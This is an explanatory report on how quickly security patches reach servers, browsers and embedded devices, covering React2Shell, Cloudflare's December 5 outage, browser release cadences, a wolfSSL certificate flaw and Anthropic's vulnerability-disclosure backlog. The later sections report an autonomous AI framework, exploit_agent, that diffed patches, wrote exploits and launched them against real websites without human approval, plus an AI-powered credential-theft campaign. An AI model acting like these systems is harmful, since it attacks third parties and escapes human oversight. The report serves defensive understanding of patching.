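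Some flaws may have no usable firewall rule. In May 2026 the makers of React and Next.js released patches for another group of flaws. According to Vercel's notice, reposted in Host Hunters' *Next.js May 2026 security release* (2026), a firewall could not reliably block them, and Vercel deployed no new rules. Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026), however, lists existing rules against one of the flaws, which can make a server stop responding. Cloudflare was still investigating whether it could safely filter another, which lets a request skip a site's checks. One likely difficulty is that some attacks look so much like ordinary requests that blocking them would also block real visitors.

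React, Vercel and Cloudflare told site owners to patch their servers, even those behind a web firewall. The React team had helped arrange the temporary protections, but it still warned in its advisory, "You should not depend on these to secure your app." Vercel called the patch the only complete fix.

### How fast owners patched

The nonprofit Shadowserver scanned the internet for servers with the flaw. An early press figure was 77,000 addresses, which ThaiCERT's *"React2Shell" Vulnerability Actively Exploited; Over 77,000 Servers at Risk Worldwide* (2025) repeated on December 8. For the same day, Shadowserver found more than 165,000 addresses hosting 644,000 domains, according to Underhill's *Over 600K Sites Exposed to Critical React Server Components Flaw* (2025). Cyber Security News' *Over 644,000 Domains Exposed to Critical React Server Components Vulnerability* attributes the rise to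 better scanning.

The count then fell to about 137,200 by mid-December, according to OffSeq's *React2Shell Exploitation Escalates into Large-Scale Global Attacks, Forcing Emergency Mitigation*, and to about 90,300 by December 31, according to Briefly's *RondoDox Botnet Exploits Critical React2Shell Flaw to Hijack IoT Devices*.

A fall from 165,000 to 90,300 in 23 days corresponds to a patching half-life of roughly 26 days. The estimate is uncertain because Shadowserver may have changed its scans again, and the half-life counted from the announcement may well be shorter, since the quickest owners patched before December 8. Davidson also notes that scanners can raise false alarms, because some hosting providers blocked the attack inside the running program, where scans don't detect the protection. With a half-life of 26 days, a filter with a coverage of 0.5 and a block rate of 0.9 is equivalent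 to about three weeks of patching under the exposure formula.

Servers without a filter had less than three weeks to patch. The larger of Singh and colleagues' two blocks, with 511 addresses, received an average of 35,195 attempts a day in December, or about 69 per address. The peak was 88,197 on December 19. Because each server faced so many attempts, the formula overstates the filter's benefit.

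A server's owner may not notice even several break-ins. JPCERT/CC's *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell*, from Japan's center for coordinating responses to cyberattacks, reconstructs the attacks on one server. On the afternoon of December 5, two days after the flaw was announced, an intruder installed a program that used the server to mine cryptocurrency. Over the next two days, other attackers added several hidden ways to get back in. The owner learned of the attacks on the evening of December 7, when a user reported that the site's front page had changed. Someone had replaced it with a message in four languages urging the owner to install the patch.

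### Thefts from the servers that remained

React2Shell attacks continued in large numbers into February 2026. GreyNoise's sensors, some of which pose as vulnerable servers, recorded a peak of more than 430,000 attempts a day in late December and 300,000 to 400,000 a day in early January. GreyNoise (2026) counted another 1.42 million in the week to February 2, or about 200,000 a day. Two addresses sent 56% of them. These counts don't support an inference made in mid-December by Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. In *Maybe a Little Bit More Interesting React2Shell Exploit*, Ullrich (2025) took attackers' use of new variations as a sign that the supply of vulnerable systems was running out.

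Blocking those two addresses would have stopped more than half the traffic, but 1,081 others were also sending exploit attempts, and one successful attempt is enough to compromise an unpatched server. A week later, GreyNoise's *Weekly Intel OnePager 020926* (2026) reported that RondoDox, a network of hijacked devices, had joined the attacks.

Attackers also targeted servers that web firewalls probably didn't cover. In GreyNoise's figures for the week to February 2, nearly a third of the attempts went to three network ports that React developers commonly use for test servers. A programmer who leaves such a server open to the internet has probably not put a web firewall in front of it. According to Cloudflare's threat brief, some attackers also looked for equipment that companies use to give staff remote access, because its administration pages may contain React. Cloudflare's free plan was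 designed to protect ordinary websites, not test servers or remote-access equipment.

In April 2026, four months after the patch, Cisco Talos' *UAT-10608* described an automated operation that had broken into 766 servers within 24 hours. The thieves collected the stolen data on their own website and left at least one copy of the site without a password, so Cisco Talos could read the data. The thieves had taken database passwords from about 92% of the servers, private keys for logging in to other machines from 78%, and working keys for the payment company Stripe from 11%.

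Attackers can use a stolen login key to get into an organization's other machines, including patched ones, so websites that share keys are closer to Varian's weakest-link case than they appear.

A much larger theft followed in November 2026. An AI-powered campaign used the same flaw to steal more than 50,000 passwords and keys from over 19,000 victims, linked to more than 400 organizations, according to CloudSEK's *React2Keys* (November 30, 2026). The main run lasted from November 9 to 19, according to ThreatRoundup's *React2Keys* (2026).

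If owners had kept patching with a half-life of 26 days, fewer than 30 of the 90,300 servers counted on December 31 would still have been vulnerable by November 9. The actual number was at least several hundred times as high. Some owners evidently never patch, so a half-life measured in the first month is a poor guide to how long the last servers will stay vulnerable. Others may have put new servers online with old versions of the software. The attacker checked public records of new website certificates every three minutes and could probe a new server within minutes of its going live. The attacker also planted a login key that keeps working after the owner installs the patch, so patching alone no longer protects these victims.

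### What a hosting company can refuse

A hosting company, unlike a firewall operator, controls whether a new version of a site goes online. Vercel's *React2Shell Security Bulletin* (2025) says the company used this control to block any new deployment that contained a vulnerable version of Next.js. Developers with vulnerable sites had to patch them before making any other change, even correcting a spelling mistake. The block also kept new vulnerable sites off Vercel.

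It did nothing for sites that nobody was changing. Vercel made patching those sites easier, though their owners still had to decide to do it. Customers saw a warning banner when their live site was vulnerable, and they could find and update the affected components with a single command. From December 8, an automated agent could also write the fix to a site's code and submit it for the owner's approval.

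A site often has older copies online, such as previews that developers made to show colleagues a change, and these can stay vulnerable after the main site is patched. Vercel advised owners to restrict access to them. It also urged anyone whose site had been online and unpatched at 21:00 UTC on December 4 to replace its passwords and keys, beginning with the most important, because attackers could have stolen them before the site was patched.

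Vercel's refusal of vulnerable Next.js versions covered only its own customers. If every hosting company had done the same, the November attacker would have found fewer new servers to break into. But Next.js is free software that anyone can run on a rented or private machine, where no company checks the version.

### The outage of December 5

Cloudflare's firewall can only check the part of a request that it holds in memory, which on December 5 was limited to 128 kilobytes. Next.js accepts requests of up to 1 megabyte by default. To protect as many customers as possible, Cloudflare began raising its limit to 1 megabyte about eight hours after the first real exploit reached Singh and colleagues. The change probably mattered for few requests, because 99% of those that the React rules caught were no larger than 66.5 kilobytes, although that figure excludes attacks that the rules missed.

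The same day, Cloudflare (2025) published an account of what went wrong. Its engineers were sending out the larger limit gradually, as they did with new software, when they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle it. Nobody needed the tool at that moment and it didn't affect customers' traffic, so they switched it off. They did this through a different system, which sends settings to every server within seconds rather than gradually.

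The tool used a special type of rule that runs another set of rules. Cloudflare's staff had often used the emergency switch that turns off a faulty rule, but never on a rule of this type. The servers correctly skipped the rule, but then tried to read the results it would have produced, and the program failed because there were none. The mistake had been in the code for many years.

The setting went out at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network by 08:48. Affected sites answered almost every request with an error. Automatic alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50. Its engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and traffic was back to normal a minute later. For about 25 minutes, the fault affected customers who accounted for 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles, which is equivalent to losing all of Cloudflare's web traffic for about seven minutes.

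A site failed only if it ran on an older version of Cloudflare's software and had the paid set of firewall rules switched on, so the outage hit customers who had chosen to have the protection. The cause was a hurried attempt to improve the React rule, which had been running for more than two days and worked properly throughout.

### What the remedies cost in speed

This was Cloudflare's second large failure in three weeks. On November 18 a faulty data file for detecting automated visitors had disrupted its network for more than two hours, also after reaching every server almost at once. On December 19 the company announced a plan called "Code Orange: Fail Small" and prioritized it over all other work. The main change was to send out settings by staged rollout, to a small share of machines first and then to more if nothing breaks. Cloudflare already did this for new software but not for settings.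 New software went to its own employees first, then to free customers and then to growing shares of the rest, with an automatic return to the old version if problems appeared.

A staged rollout would probably have contained the December failure. The alerts came three minutes after the change, so even a ten-minute first stage might have been long enough to notice the errors while only a few sites were down. Automatic reversal would also have saved most of the 21 minutes between Cloudflare declaring the incident and fixing it. In both outages, Cloudflare's own security systems had kept some staff from reaching the tools they needed, and the plan included emergency access for such cases.

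In a follow-up post in spring 2026, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* team reported that the work was complete. Most internal settings changes no longer reach the network instantly. If a server receives a file it can't read, it keeps using the last good one. If there is no good one, the system either fails open, which lets traffic through with reduced functions, or fails closed, which stops it. Cloudflare has decided which of these each system should do. For a firewall, failing open keeps the site running but may let attacks in.

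On February 20, 2026, Cloudflare had another outage, which Cloudflare (2026) traced to a change made as part of the "Fail Small" rebuilding. To make the process safer, engineers had been automating the removal of customers' address ranges from the network, which staff had previously done by hand.

Staged rollout delays protection for most customers. Cloudflare argues that it rarely needs to change its whole network instantly, and the React case supports this, because the December 2 rule could have taken twelve hours to reach everyone and still have been in place before the announcement. When attackers learn of a flaw first, as they did with PHP, they can break into sites that are still waiting for the rule, and even a one-hour rollout would be far too slow against a worm like Slammer.

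When Cloudflare releases a new defense to its free customers first, they are protected sooner but are also the first affected by any mistake in it. Paying customers get the defense later, after it has run on free customers' sites.

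## Browsers that update themselves

A web browser runs on the user's machine, but its maker can patch it almost as directly as Cloudflare changes a firewall rule. In April 2026 Mozilla released Firefox 150, which fixed 271 vulnerabilities. Its engineers had found them while testing an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic was then sharing only with selected organizations. The same team had fixed 22 security bugs in Firefox 148 with the help of an older Anthropic model, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026).

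Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote that post and was optimistic about the number. Attackers used to have the advantage because they could spend months of skilled work to find a single flaw, while defenders had to find them all. If a machine makes every flaw easy to find, defenders can find them all. Holley reports that the model found every kind of flaw that human experts find, and none that an elite expert could not have found. He concludes that "the defects are finite," but warns that programs written with AI could become too complex for people to understand.

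New features also introduce new flaws. Not every one of the 271 flaws was a way into a computer on its own. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a process with few rights, so an attacker usually has to combine a flaw in the code that displays pages with another in the sandbox. A fix protects people only once the new version is running on their machines.

### From a code change to a running browser

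A normal change to Firefox first goes into Nightly, a test version that Mozilla rebuilds every day. It then moves to Beta, which more people test, and finally to the release that most people use. Mozilla told its translators that each stage now lasts two weeks. A change therefore takes two to four weeks to reach the public, depending on when it enters Nightly during that stage.

An urgent fix can skip most of this. Engineers copy it into the version already in use, and Mozilla sends it out in a small update called a dot release. *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151* (Meehan, 2026) lists the steps as build, approval by testers and staged rollout.

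Building turns the programmers' code into a program for each operating system. Mozilla also signs the update with a secret key, and the updater on the user's machine rejects any file whose signature doesn't match. This prevents someone who controls a café's Wi-Fi from installing a false update, but it would not catch a faulty update that Mozilla had signed.

Every copy of Firefox regularly contacts Mozilla's update server. During a staged rollout, the server offers the new version to more copies as long as crash reports stay normal. The browser downloads the update in the background and switches to it at the next restart.

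| Step | Who controls it | What can delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Write and test the fix | Maker | A difficult flaw, or too many at once |
| Build and sign | Maker | Little, since it is mostly automatic |
| Staged rollout | Maker | Caution about new faults |
| Download | Nobody has to act | The machine is off, or someone has disabled updates |
| Restart | User | Open tabs and unfinished work |

The restart is the one step the maker can't complete alone. A browser left open for three weeks keeps running the old code, even though the patched version is already on the disk. Makers have made restarting less disruptive by having the browser reopen the same tabs afterwards, and company administrators can force a restart.

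The route for browser updates varies slightly between devices. On Windows and macOS the browser has its own updater, while on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, Firefox comes through the system's Snap store or Mozilla's own software source, according to OMG! Ubuntu (2026). Phones get browser updates through an app store, which adds a second chokepoint.

### How quickly users reach a new version

Thomas Duebendorfer and Stefan Frei measured the effect of automatic delivery in *Why Silent Updates Boost Security* (2009), using browser versions recorded in Google's server logs. Three weeks after a release, 97% of Chrome users had the latest version, against 85% for Firefox, 53% for Safari and 24% for Opera. Chrome updated without prompting users, while Opera users had to install a whole new copy. If the share of users on older versions fell with a constant half-life, that half-life would be about 4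 days for Chrome, 8 for Firefox, 19 for Safari and 53 for Opera. For the servers with the React flaw, the half-life was roughly 26 days.

Those figures are old, and Firefox has since automated its updates much further, though this didn't close the gap immediately. In 2011, when both browsers released a new version every six weeks, the monitoring company Pingdom noticed that a good number of Firefox users still stayed on an older version after each release, and that Chrome was doing better.

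As with the React servers, a half-life is a poor guide to how long the slowest users take to update. *Quantification of deviations from rationality with heavy-tails in human dynamics* (2010) used daily version shares from Google to fit 44 curves of how long people waited before updating their browsers. The waiting times had heavy tails, meaning very long waits were much more common than a constant half-life would predict.

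In an invented example with a constant half-life of 4 days, about 0.1% of users are still on the old version after 40 days. If the share remaining after t days is instead 1/(1 + t/4), half of the users have still updated by day 4, but about 9% have not by day 40. The two groups would be hard to tell apart from the first week alone.

A browser maker can at least investigate the copies that are out of date, because many copies send data back to it. Mozilla's *Firefox Application Update Out Of Date Dashboard* uses a sample of about 1% of the reporting copies, and separates those that should have updated by now from those that have not yet met the conditions for an update. No one has a comparable view of a million separately owned web servers, so Shadowserver had to scan the internet for the React flaw.

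### The move to two-week releases

Both large independent browser makers sped up their releases in 2026. Google had cut Chrome's release cycle from six weeks to four in 2021 and added weekly security updates in 2023, according to VOI's *Google Chrome Will Release the Latest Version Every Two Weeks* (2026). With Chrome 153, on September 8, Google moved to a new version every two weeks. The change covers just under 69% of desktop browsing worldwide, by the Statcounter estimate of Chrome's share in heise online's *Google shortens Chrome browser release cycle from four to two weeks*.

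Mozilla changed its schedule twice. Until May it released a new Firefox every four weeks, with one planned dot release in between, and Meehan wrote that finished fixes were waiting weeks for release. Starting with Firefox 151, the plan allowed for three dot releases per cycle, but Firefox 152 needed six. On September 1 Mozilla switched to a two-week cycle, as it explained in *Firefox new release cadence and what to expect* (2026). Mozilla considers the new schedule an experiment and may still change it.

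A fix that is ready at a random moment and has to wait for the next scheduled release waits half the interval on average. Shortening the interval from four weeks to two cuts the average wait from 14 days to 7. The gain is smaller for Chrome's urgent security fixes, because weekly updates had already brought their average wait down to three or four days. Firefox also still sends out dot releases between scheduled ones. Version 159.0.1, with one security fix, arrived on November 3, halfway through a two-week cycle, according to Releasebot's *Firefox Updates & Release Notes*.

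Mason and Ravichandran (2026), in *Fresher features, faster fixes*, give another reason for Google's change. AI tools are finding more flaws, so there are more patches to handle, and frequent releases make them easier to manage. This is probably because engineers have to copy fixes between versions of the code, which differ less when they are only two weeks apart. A smaller release also makes it easier to find the change that broke something.

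More frequent releases create more support work. Mozilla receives about 30% more questions than usual in the ten days after a release, many of them about crashes, lost data or a button that has moved. The change from a four-week to a two-week cycle increased these busy periods from ten days in every 28 to ten in every 14, and Mozilla worries that the volunteers who answer the questions will burn out. Users who lose data after an update may also switch updates off.

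### Why Windows takes longer

Windows also updates itself, but its owners have more ways to delay the updates. Microsoft has long released most security fixes for Windows once a month, on the second Tuesday, so a finished fix waits about 15 days on average to be released. Companies can then postpone the monthly update by up to 30 days through Microsoft's standard settings, or control it entirely with their own software. They use the time to try the update on a few machines, because a change to the operating system can break any program that runs on it, while a fault in a browser update usually breaks only the browser.

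The computer then has to reboot, because Windows can't replace some of its files while it is using them, and its core stays in memory until the machine shuts down. Restarting a browser takes seconds, but restarting a computer closes everything its user had open, and restarting a server interrupts whatever depends on it. Many companies therefore wait for a night or a weekend. Microsoft can now change the running code on some business machines without a restart, which it calls hotpatching, but those machines still need a reboot every few months.

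Suppose a company postpones the update by two weeks and then gives its staff five days to restart. Its last machines would get the fix 19 days after Microsoft published it. In a browser with a 4-day half-life, about 96% of users would have the fix by then.

The monthly package is also growing. Microsoft expects its number of patches to "continue trending larger for some time," according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an account of how about 50 organizations used Mythos Preview to find flaws in their software. As the package grows, companies have more patches to test, but also more reason to install them quickly.

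### What attackers learn from a fix

A patch shows where the flaw was, because anyone can compare the program before and after the change and work out what was wrong. Keeping the source code secret makes this harder but doesn't prevent it, since the finished programs can be compared too. The problem is worse for Firefox and Chrome, because their code is public and a fix can appear there before any user has it. Mason and Ravichandran want to keep this delay as short as possible. Security people call a flaw with a published fix an n-day, as opposed to a zero-day, which attackers use before a fix exists.

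According to Anthropic, the convention is for the finder of a flaw to wait about 45 days after the patch before publishing the details, so that users have time to update. But the delay only hinders attackers who need those details to exploit the flaw.

In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers who didn't need it. This report is the source of the finding about patches and AI mentioned at the start. Google's analysts found a framework called exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left exposed to the internet. The framework used several AI models to compare popular web applications before and after each patch announcement, look for the flaw, write an exploit and run it. No person had to approve any of these steps. Riley's *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (2026) points out that two months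 earlier, the same analysts had not yet seen a fully autonomous system used on real targets.

The same server held data stolen from victims. According to Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, the operator wrote notes in Russian and seems to have been most interested in French websites about media, entertainment and education. The server also held scripts for removing hidden access that other attackers had installed, so several groups were evidently competing for the same unpatched servers.

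This is only one operation, and its operators were careless enough to leave their server open. Google's analysts found that such frameworks are noisy and fairly easy to detect for now, and after the PHP patches, defenders had to sort through many AI-written exploits that didn't work. The targets were web applications, not browsers, and a browser's sandbox makes a working exploit harder to write. But the method needs only an old version and a new one, and every browser release gives attackers a new version to compare with the old.

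Neither Riley nor Markovic says how long exploit_agent took, but another case in Riley's article suggests how short the time can be. After two flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing office printers, became public in late August, security researchers used AI models to produce working exploits within a day, and attackers can use similar models.

### The last machines without the patch

Faster exploits change what a quick update is worth. Suppose that an exploit appears e days after the patch and that updating has a constant half-life h. The average time for which a machine is exposed to the exploit is then

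(h / ln 2) · 2^(−e/h).

| Half-life of updating | Exploit after 30 days | Exploit after 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 8 seconds | 2.0 days |
| 4 days | 46 minutes | 4.9 days |
| 26 days | 17 days | 37 days |

Halving a browser's 4-day half-life would have cut its users' average exposure by only 46 minutes when an exploit took a month, because the browser was already practically safe. The same improvement saves nearly three days when an exploit takes a day. Slow updaters are still much worse off, but they were badly exposed in both cases. These averages are too low for real browsers, because more users update very late than a half-life implies.

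The cost of an exploit matters as well as its speed. In another invented example, a skilled person needs $50,000 worth of time to turn a patch into an exploit, and each hijacked machine brings in $5. The work pays only if at least 10,000 machines are still unpatched, so the last few thousand owners are safe from that attacker. If AI does the same work for $50, ten machines are enough. Anyone still running Firefox 149 also has at least the 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in the next version, and an attacker who can examine them cheaply doesn't need to pick the most promising one first.

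Google's analysts expect attackers to prefer this kind of work to searching for unknown flaws, because a patch narrows the search to a small amount of code. So far both are increasing. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that published flaws and exploits both nearly doubled in number between January and August. Attackers used 22 zero-days in August alone. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 in all of 2025, or about eight a month.

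Automatic updates can't protect against a zero-day until the browser's maker has a patch, but they limit how long the flaw stays useful to attackers afterwards. TechRadar's *Google reveals huge number of zero-days patched in 2025* notes that attackers have been turning from browsers to companies' internal systems. Automatic updates may be one reason for this shift, and stronger sandboxes and the value of what companies store may be others.

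### Copies that the updates don't reach

Chrome is built on Chromium, code that Google publishes and other companies use in their own browsers. Many desktop programs, including chat applications, also contain a copy of it. When Google fixes a flaw in Chromium, each company that makes one of these browsers or programs has to adapt the new code to its own changes, test the result and release it. Updating Chrome doesn't protect the other programs on the same computer, because each has its own copy of Chromium. Attackers can study Google's published fix to learn about the flaw and exploit it in products that haven't been updated.

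Microsoft and Brave, which both build browsers on Chromium, are also moving to shorter cycles, according to Mason and Ravichandran. Smaller makers may find this difficult. BlogGeek.me's *Chrome moves to a 2 week release cycle* reports that companies building on Chromium have complained about having to keep pace. Google's *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle* describes a channel for these companies and for large companies, called Extended Stable, which gets a new version only every eight weeks.

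Firefox has the same problem on a smaller scale. Researchers use OpenWPM, a tool built on Firefox, to visit large numbers of websites automatically and study how they track people. *Analysing and strengthening OpenWPM's reliability* (2022) found that the tool came with an outdated version of Firefox on 398 of the 561 days studied, or 71%. Mozilla had already released a newer version each time, so the delay came entirely from the people who had to adopt it, who were specialists and knew that new versions existed.

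Companies that manage many computers can turn off a browser's automatic updates and distribute new versions themselves, often because an update once broke an important internal website. One administrator then decides when perhaps ten thousand machines get patched. A good administrator can update them faster than the public updates its own, since one command forces a restart. But if the administrator is slow, every machine stays open to the same exploit, on a network where one infected machine may be enough to reach the rest.

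Browser makers and users disagree about how much safety the slower official channels give up. OMG! Ubuntu sees no conflict between stability and safety in Firefox's Extended Support Release, because it gets regular security updates. Google offers a similar channel for Chrome but recommends the two-week version as the most secure choice for companies, according to Help Net Security's *Google speeds up Chrome updates with new security-focused release cycle*. Google's position is easier to defend, since somebody has to adapt each fix to the older code and may leave out the less serious ones. But a slow channel also spares its users any flaws introduced with the newest features.

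Automatic browser updates don't reach some older machines. Chrome stopped supporting Windows 7 and 8.1 in early 2023, and the last version that runs on them is 109. Mozilla kept sending security fixes to those systems for longer, through an old version of Firefox that it maintained separately. Microsoft ended regular support for Windows 10 in October 2025 and offered further security updates only to computers enrolled in an extension program. Like the servers running PHP 8.1, machines that get none of these updates stay exposed until their owners replace the operating system or the computer.

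## A flaw in a library built into billions of devices

Mozilla can fix Firefox on its users' machines because it runs the server that updates them, but the makers of wolfSSL have no such access. wolfSSL is a library, ready-made code that other programmers build into their products, and it handles encrypted connections in routers, smart home sensors and industrial equipment. Anthropic puts the number of devices that use it in the billions. In March 2026 Mythos Preview found a flaw in the library, CVE-2026-5194, that let an attacker forge the certificates a device relies on to recognize a genuine server.

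A trusted organization called a certificate authority signs each certificate, which links a public key to a website. To check the signature, a device condenses the certificate into a short number called a digest, then tests the signature against the digest and the authority's public key. According to Anthropic's record of the flaw, *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*, wolfSSL never checked that the signing method named in the certificate matched the authority's type of key. A mismatch could make wolfSSL skip the digest, so the check no longer depended on the certificate's contents. An attacker who knew only the authority's public key, which anyone can look up, could forge a certificate for any bank or email provider.

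Not all of the billions of devices were vulnerable. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *wolfSSL security advisory (AV26-344)* (2026) lists versions from 3.12.0 up to but not including 5.9.1 as affected. The release notes, which Solar Designer (2026) reposted in *wolfSSL 5.9.1 CVE and non-CVE fixes*, recommend the update for copies that check certificates and support certain combinations of signature methods. An attacker also has to get between the device and the real server, for example by controlling the device's Wi-Fi network. That makes mass attacks harder than with React2Shell, where a single web request was enough.

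The devices themselves need the patch, because a central filter is of little use against this flaw. The forged certificate arrives in the reply to a connection that the device opened, so it never passes through a web application firewall. Internet providers can't easily look for forged certificates either, because TLS 1.3, the current version of the main encryption protocol, encrypts certificates so that only the two ends of the connection can read them.

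### From the library to the owner

Anthropic reported the flaw on March 26, and the maintainers acknowledged it the same day. wolfSSL says the fix took one day. The corrected version, 5.9.1, came out on April 8, 13 days after the report. The company sells licenses and support, so it has paid staff to fix flaws, but it can't make anyone else install the new version.

Many device makers get the library as part of a larger package, whose maintainers have to update it first. OpenWrt, a free operating system for routers, included the new version in its May 6 release, according to OpenWrt (2026), four weeks after wolfSSL published it. Debian, a version of Linux, was slower. In August its *CVE-2026-5194* page listed the flaw as fixed in an older release, bookworm, but not in the newer one, trixie. Mind's undated status page, *CVE-2026-5194*, lists two releases of Yocto, a kit manufacturers use to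 build their own Linux systems, as still exploitable.

The product maker must then put the new library into its firmware, the software stored in the device, and test it on every model it supports. It may not know that it uses wolfSSL if the library came inside a chip supplier's software. Some makers are far behind the packages they build on. In *OpenWRT 25.12.3 fixes many CVE's*, a discussion on the forum of the router maker GL.iNet, an owner asked when one model would get firmware newer than November 2025. Another replied that the company was preparing an update but did not consider it a high priority. These routers may not have the certificate flaw, since a maker can add a single fix to old firmware. But the model's firmware used OpenWrt 24.10, and OpenWrt (2026) had announced in March that it would stop security updates for that version after September.

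A hurried update can add a new flaw. wolfSSL's table lists another flaw, in versions 5.8.4 to 5.9.1, that makes some programs accept false certificates. A maker that moved from 5.8.2 to 5.9.1 in April therefore removed one certificate flaw but, in some configurations, added another. wolfSSL fixed the second flaw in version 5.9.2. Debian avoided it in bookworm by adding the fix for the first flaw to the old version it already used.

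Unless the device updates itself, the owner then has to learn about the new firmware and install it, often through a settings page they have never opened. For a thermostat or an industrial sensor, it may be unclear who is responsible for this.

Nobody seems to have published a count of the devices that now have the fix. Shadowserver could scan for the React flaw because web servers accept connections from anyone. The wolfSSL flaw is harder to scan for because it affects devices that open connections themselves, and most home devices sit behind a router that blocks unsolicited incoming connections. Makers could count the devices that contact their update servers.

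A device gets fixed only if its maker publishes new firmware and that firmware gets installed. If makers publish new firmware for 60% of the affected devices and owners install it on half of those, 30% of the affected devices get fixed. Automatic installation could raise that to at most 60%, because the other 40% have no new firmware to install.

Anthropic published the technical details on June 2, 55 days after the patch. If half of a browser's remaining users update every 4 days, fewer than one in 10,000 are still on the old version by then, but if a router maker needs six months to produce new firmware, all of its customers still are. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) names two flaws that Anthropic found and attackers have used, and wolfSSL's is not among them. This is mildly reassuring, although an attack on one device's connection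 would be easy to miss.

### Why patches lag behind reports

The quick repair of wolfSSL was unusual among the open-source projects (those whose code anyone can read and use) that Anthropic has scanned with its models. As of November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, or 12%. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the corresponding figures for May.

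| Flaws of all severities | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Although the share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled between the two dates, the backlog tripled, because the reported total grew by about 149 a week and the patched total by about 23. Maintainers had to read more reports than the reported total counts, because Anthropic had sent some flaws more than once. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company found many duplicates among its reports and removed them from the November totals.

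Anthropic's best-known figures, from May, cover only the more serious flaws. Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real, including 1,094 that were high or critical. Anthropic estimated that it had disclosed 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Many of the reports were recent, and some maintainers may have fixed flaws without announcing it. But maintainers were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

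Anthropic also wrote that a serious flaw takes two weeks on average to patch. That is a poor guide to how long a newly reported flaw will wait, because such an average can include only flaws that already have a patch, which leaves out the slowest cases. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by May 22. Even if all 629 patches known in November were for those flaws, 967 would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Some of those were probably duplicates, and maintainers may have decided that others didn't need fixing.

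Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, counts only 217 fixes and calls the result "a staggering failure." Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared this count with Anthropic's own numbers. Maintainers had released patches for 629 flaws, and 217 of these had the status "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. The 629 figure better measures how many flaws have a patch, since it includes patches from maintainers who never replied to the flaw report. Neither number includes flaws that Anthropic's partner companies found and fixed in their own products.

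Garrity's complaint about the burden on maintainers is stronger. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they reviewed only about 17% of all findings. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly, without outside review, in some cases because maintainers had asked for everything. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes the effect on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic. By VulnCheck's count, curl had published 34 of them, of which it had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and not yet decided on nine.

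Someone has to spend time on each false report before dismissing it. Since October 26, according to Cornelißen, curl has required reports of low- and medium-severity flaws to be made publicly, because so many reports were arriving from all sources. This saves the developers work but lets attackers read about a flaw before it is patched.

The number of newly discovered flaws may eventually fall. wolfSSL (2026) counted 8 flaws in release 5.8.4, 15 in 5.9.0 and 22 in 5.9.1, and attributed the rise to AI. In spring, the company wrote that it was starting to see fewer new flaws, as the easily found ones ran out and its own AI tools caught mistakes before release. But the next version, 5.9.2, fixed about 30. *High-Severity Vulnerabilities Patched in OpenSSL, WolfSSL* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the developers patched roughly a dozen more in September. One smaller batch is weak evidence of a decline,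 and each batch means another round of firmware updates for device makers.

### Companies that repair their own code

Companies that used Anthropic's tool Claude Security on their own programs patched more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after its release, or about 700 a week. That is roughly 30 times the weekly patching rate for the open-source flaws, even though the companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model that is worse at finding flaws than Mythos Preview.

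Anthropic says this is because the companies were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and confidential reporting. A company can decide which findings matter, tell its programmers to fix them, and put the new version on its servers the same day. The comparison is limited because Anthropic doesn't give the number of companies or the severity of the flaws. Many of the 2,100 may have been minor, and companies that sign up for such a tool are probably more eager than average to use it.

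wolfSSL's one-day fix suggests that paid staff matter at least as much as owning the code. Several efforts try to provide more capacity. In August Anthropic announced a fund of $35 million in credits for open-source security, according to TNW (2026), with grants for patching widely used projects and for automating the work. Credits presumably pay for the use of AI models, so they help less with the hours that a maintainer needs to review a patch. Red Hat, which sells supported versions of open-source software, fixed 400 flaws through a project called Lightwell, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*, and has opened its Lightwell Clearinghouse to all its customers. But even if every library had a patch within a day, the patches would still have to get into devices.

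### Updates from the maker or the internet provider

A manufacturer whose devices regularly check for new firmware has a chokepoint much like Mozilla's. QNAP, a Taiwanese maker of storage devices, used one in January 2022, when criminals were encrypting its customers' files with ransomware called DeadBolt. QNAP forced customers' devices to install an update it had released about a month earlier, and some owners complained that this happened even though they had turned automatic updates off. On January 26, the security company Censys counted nearly 5,000 infected devices out of about 130,000 it could see online. Soon afterwards it counted about 1,100 fewer. The real benefit was smaller than this drop suggests, because the update also removed the criminals' payment page, which Censys used to identify infected devices. Some owners who had paid needed that page to recover their files. There appears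 to be no public count of the devices that received the update.

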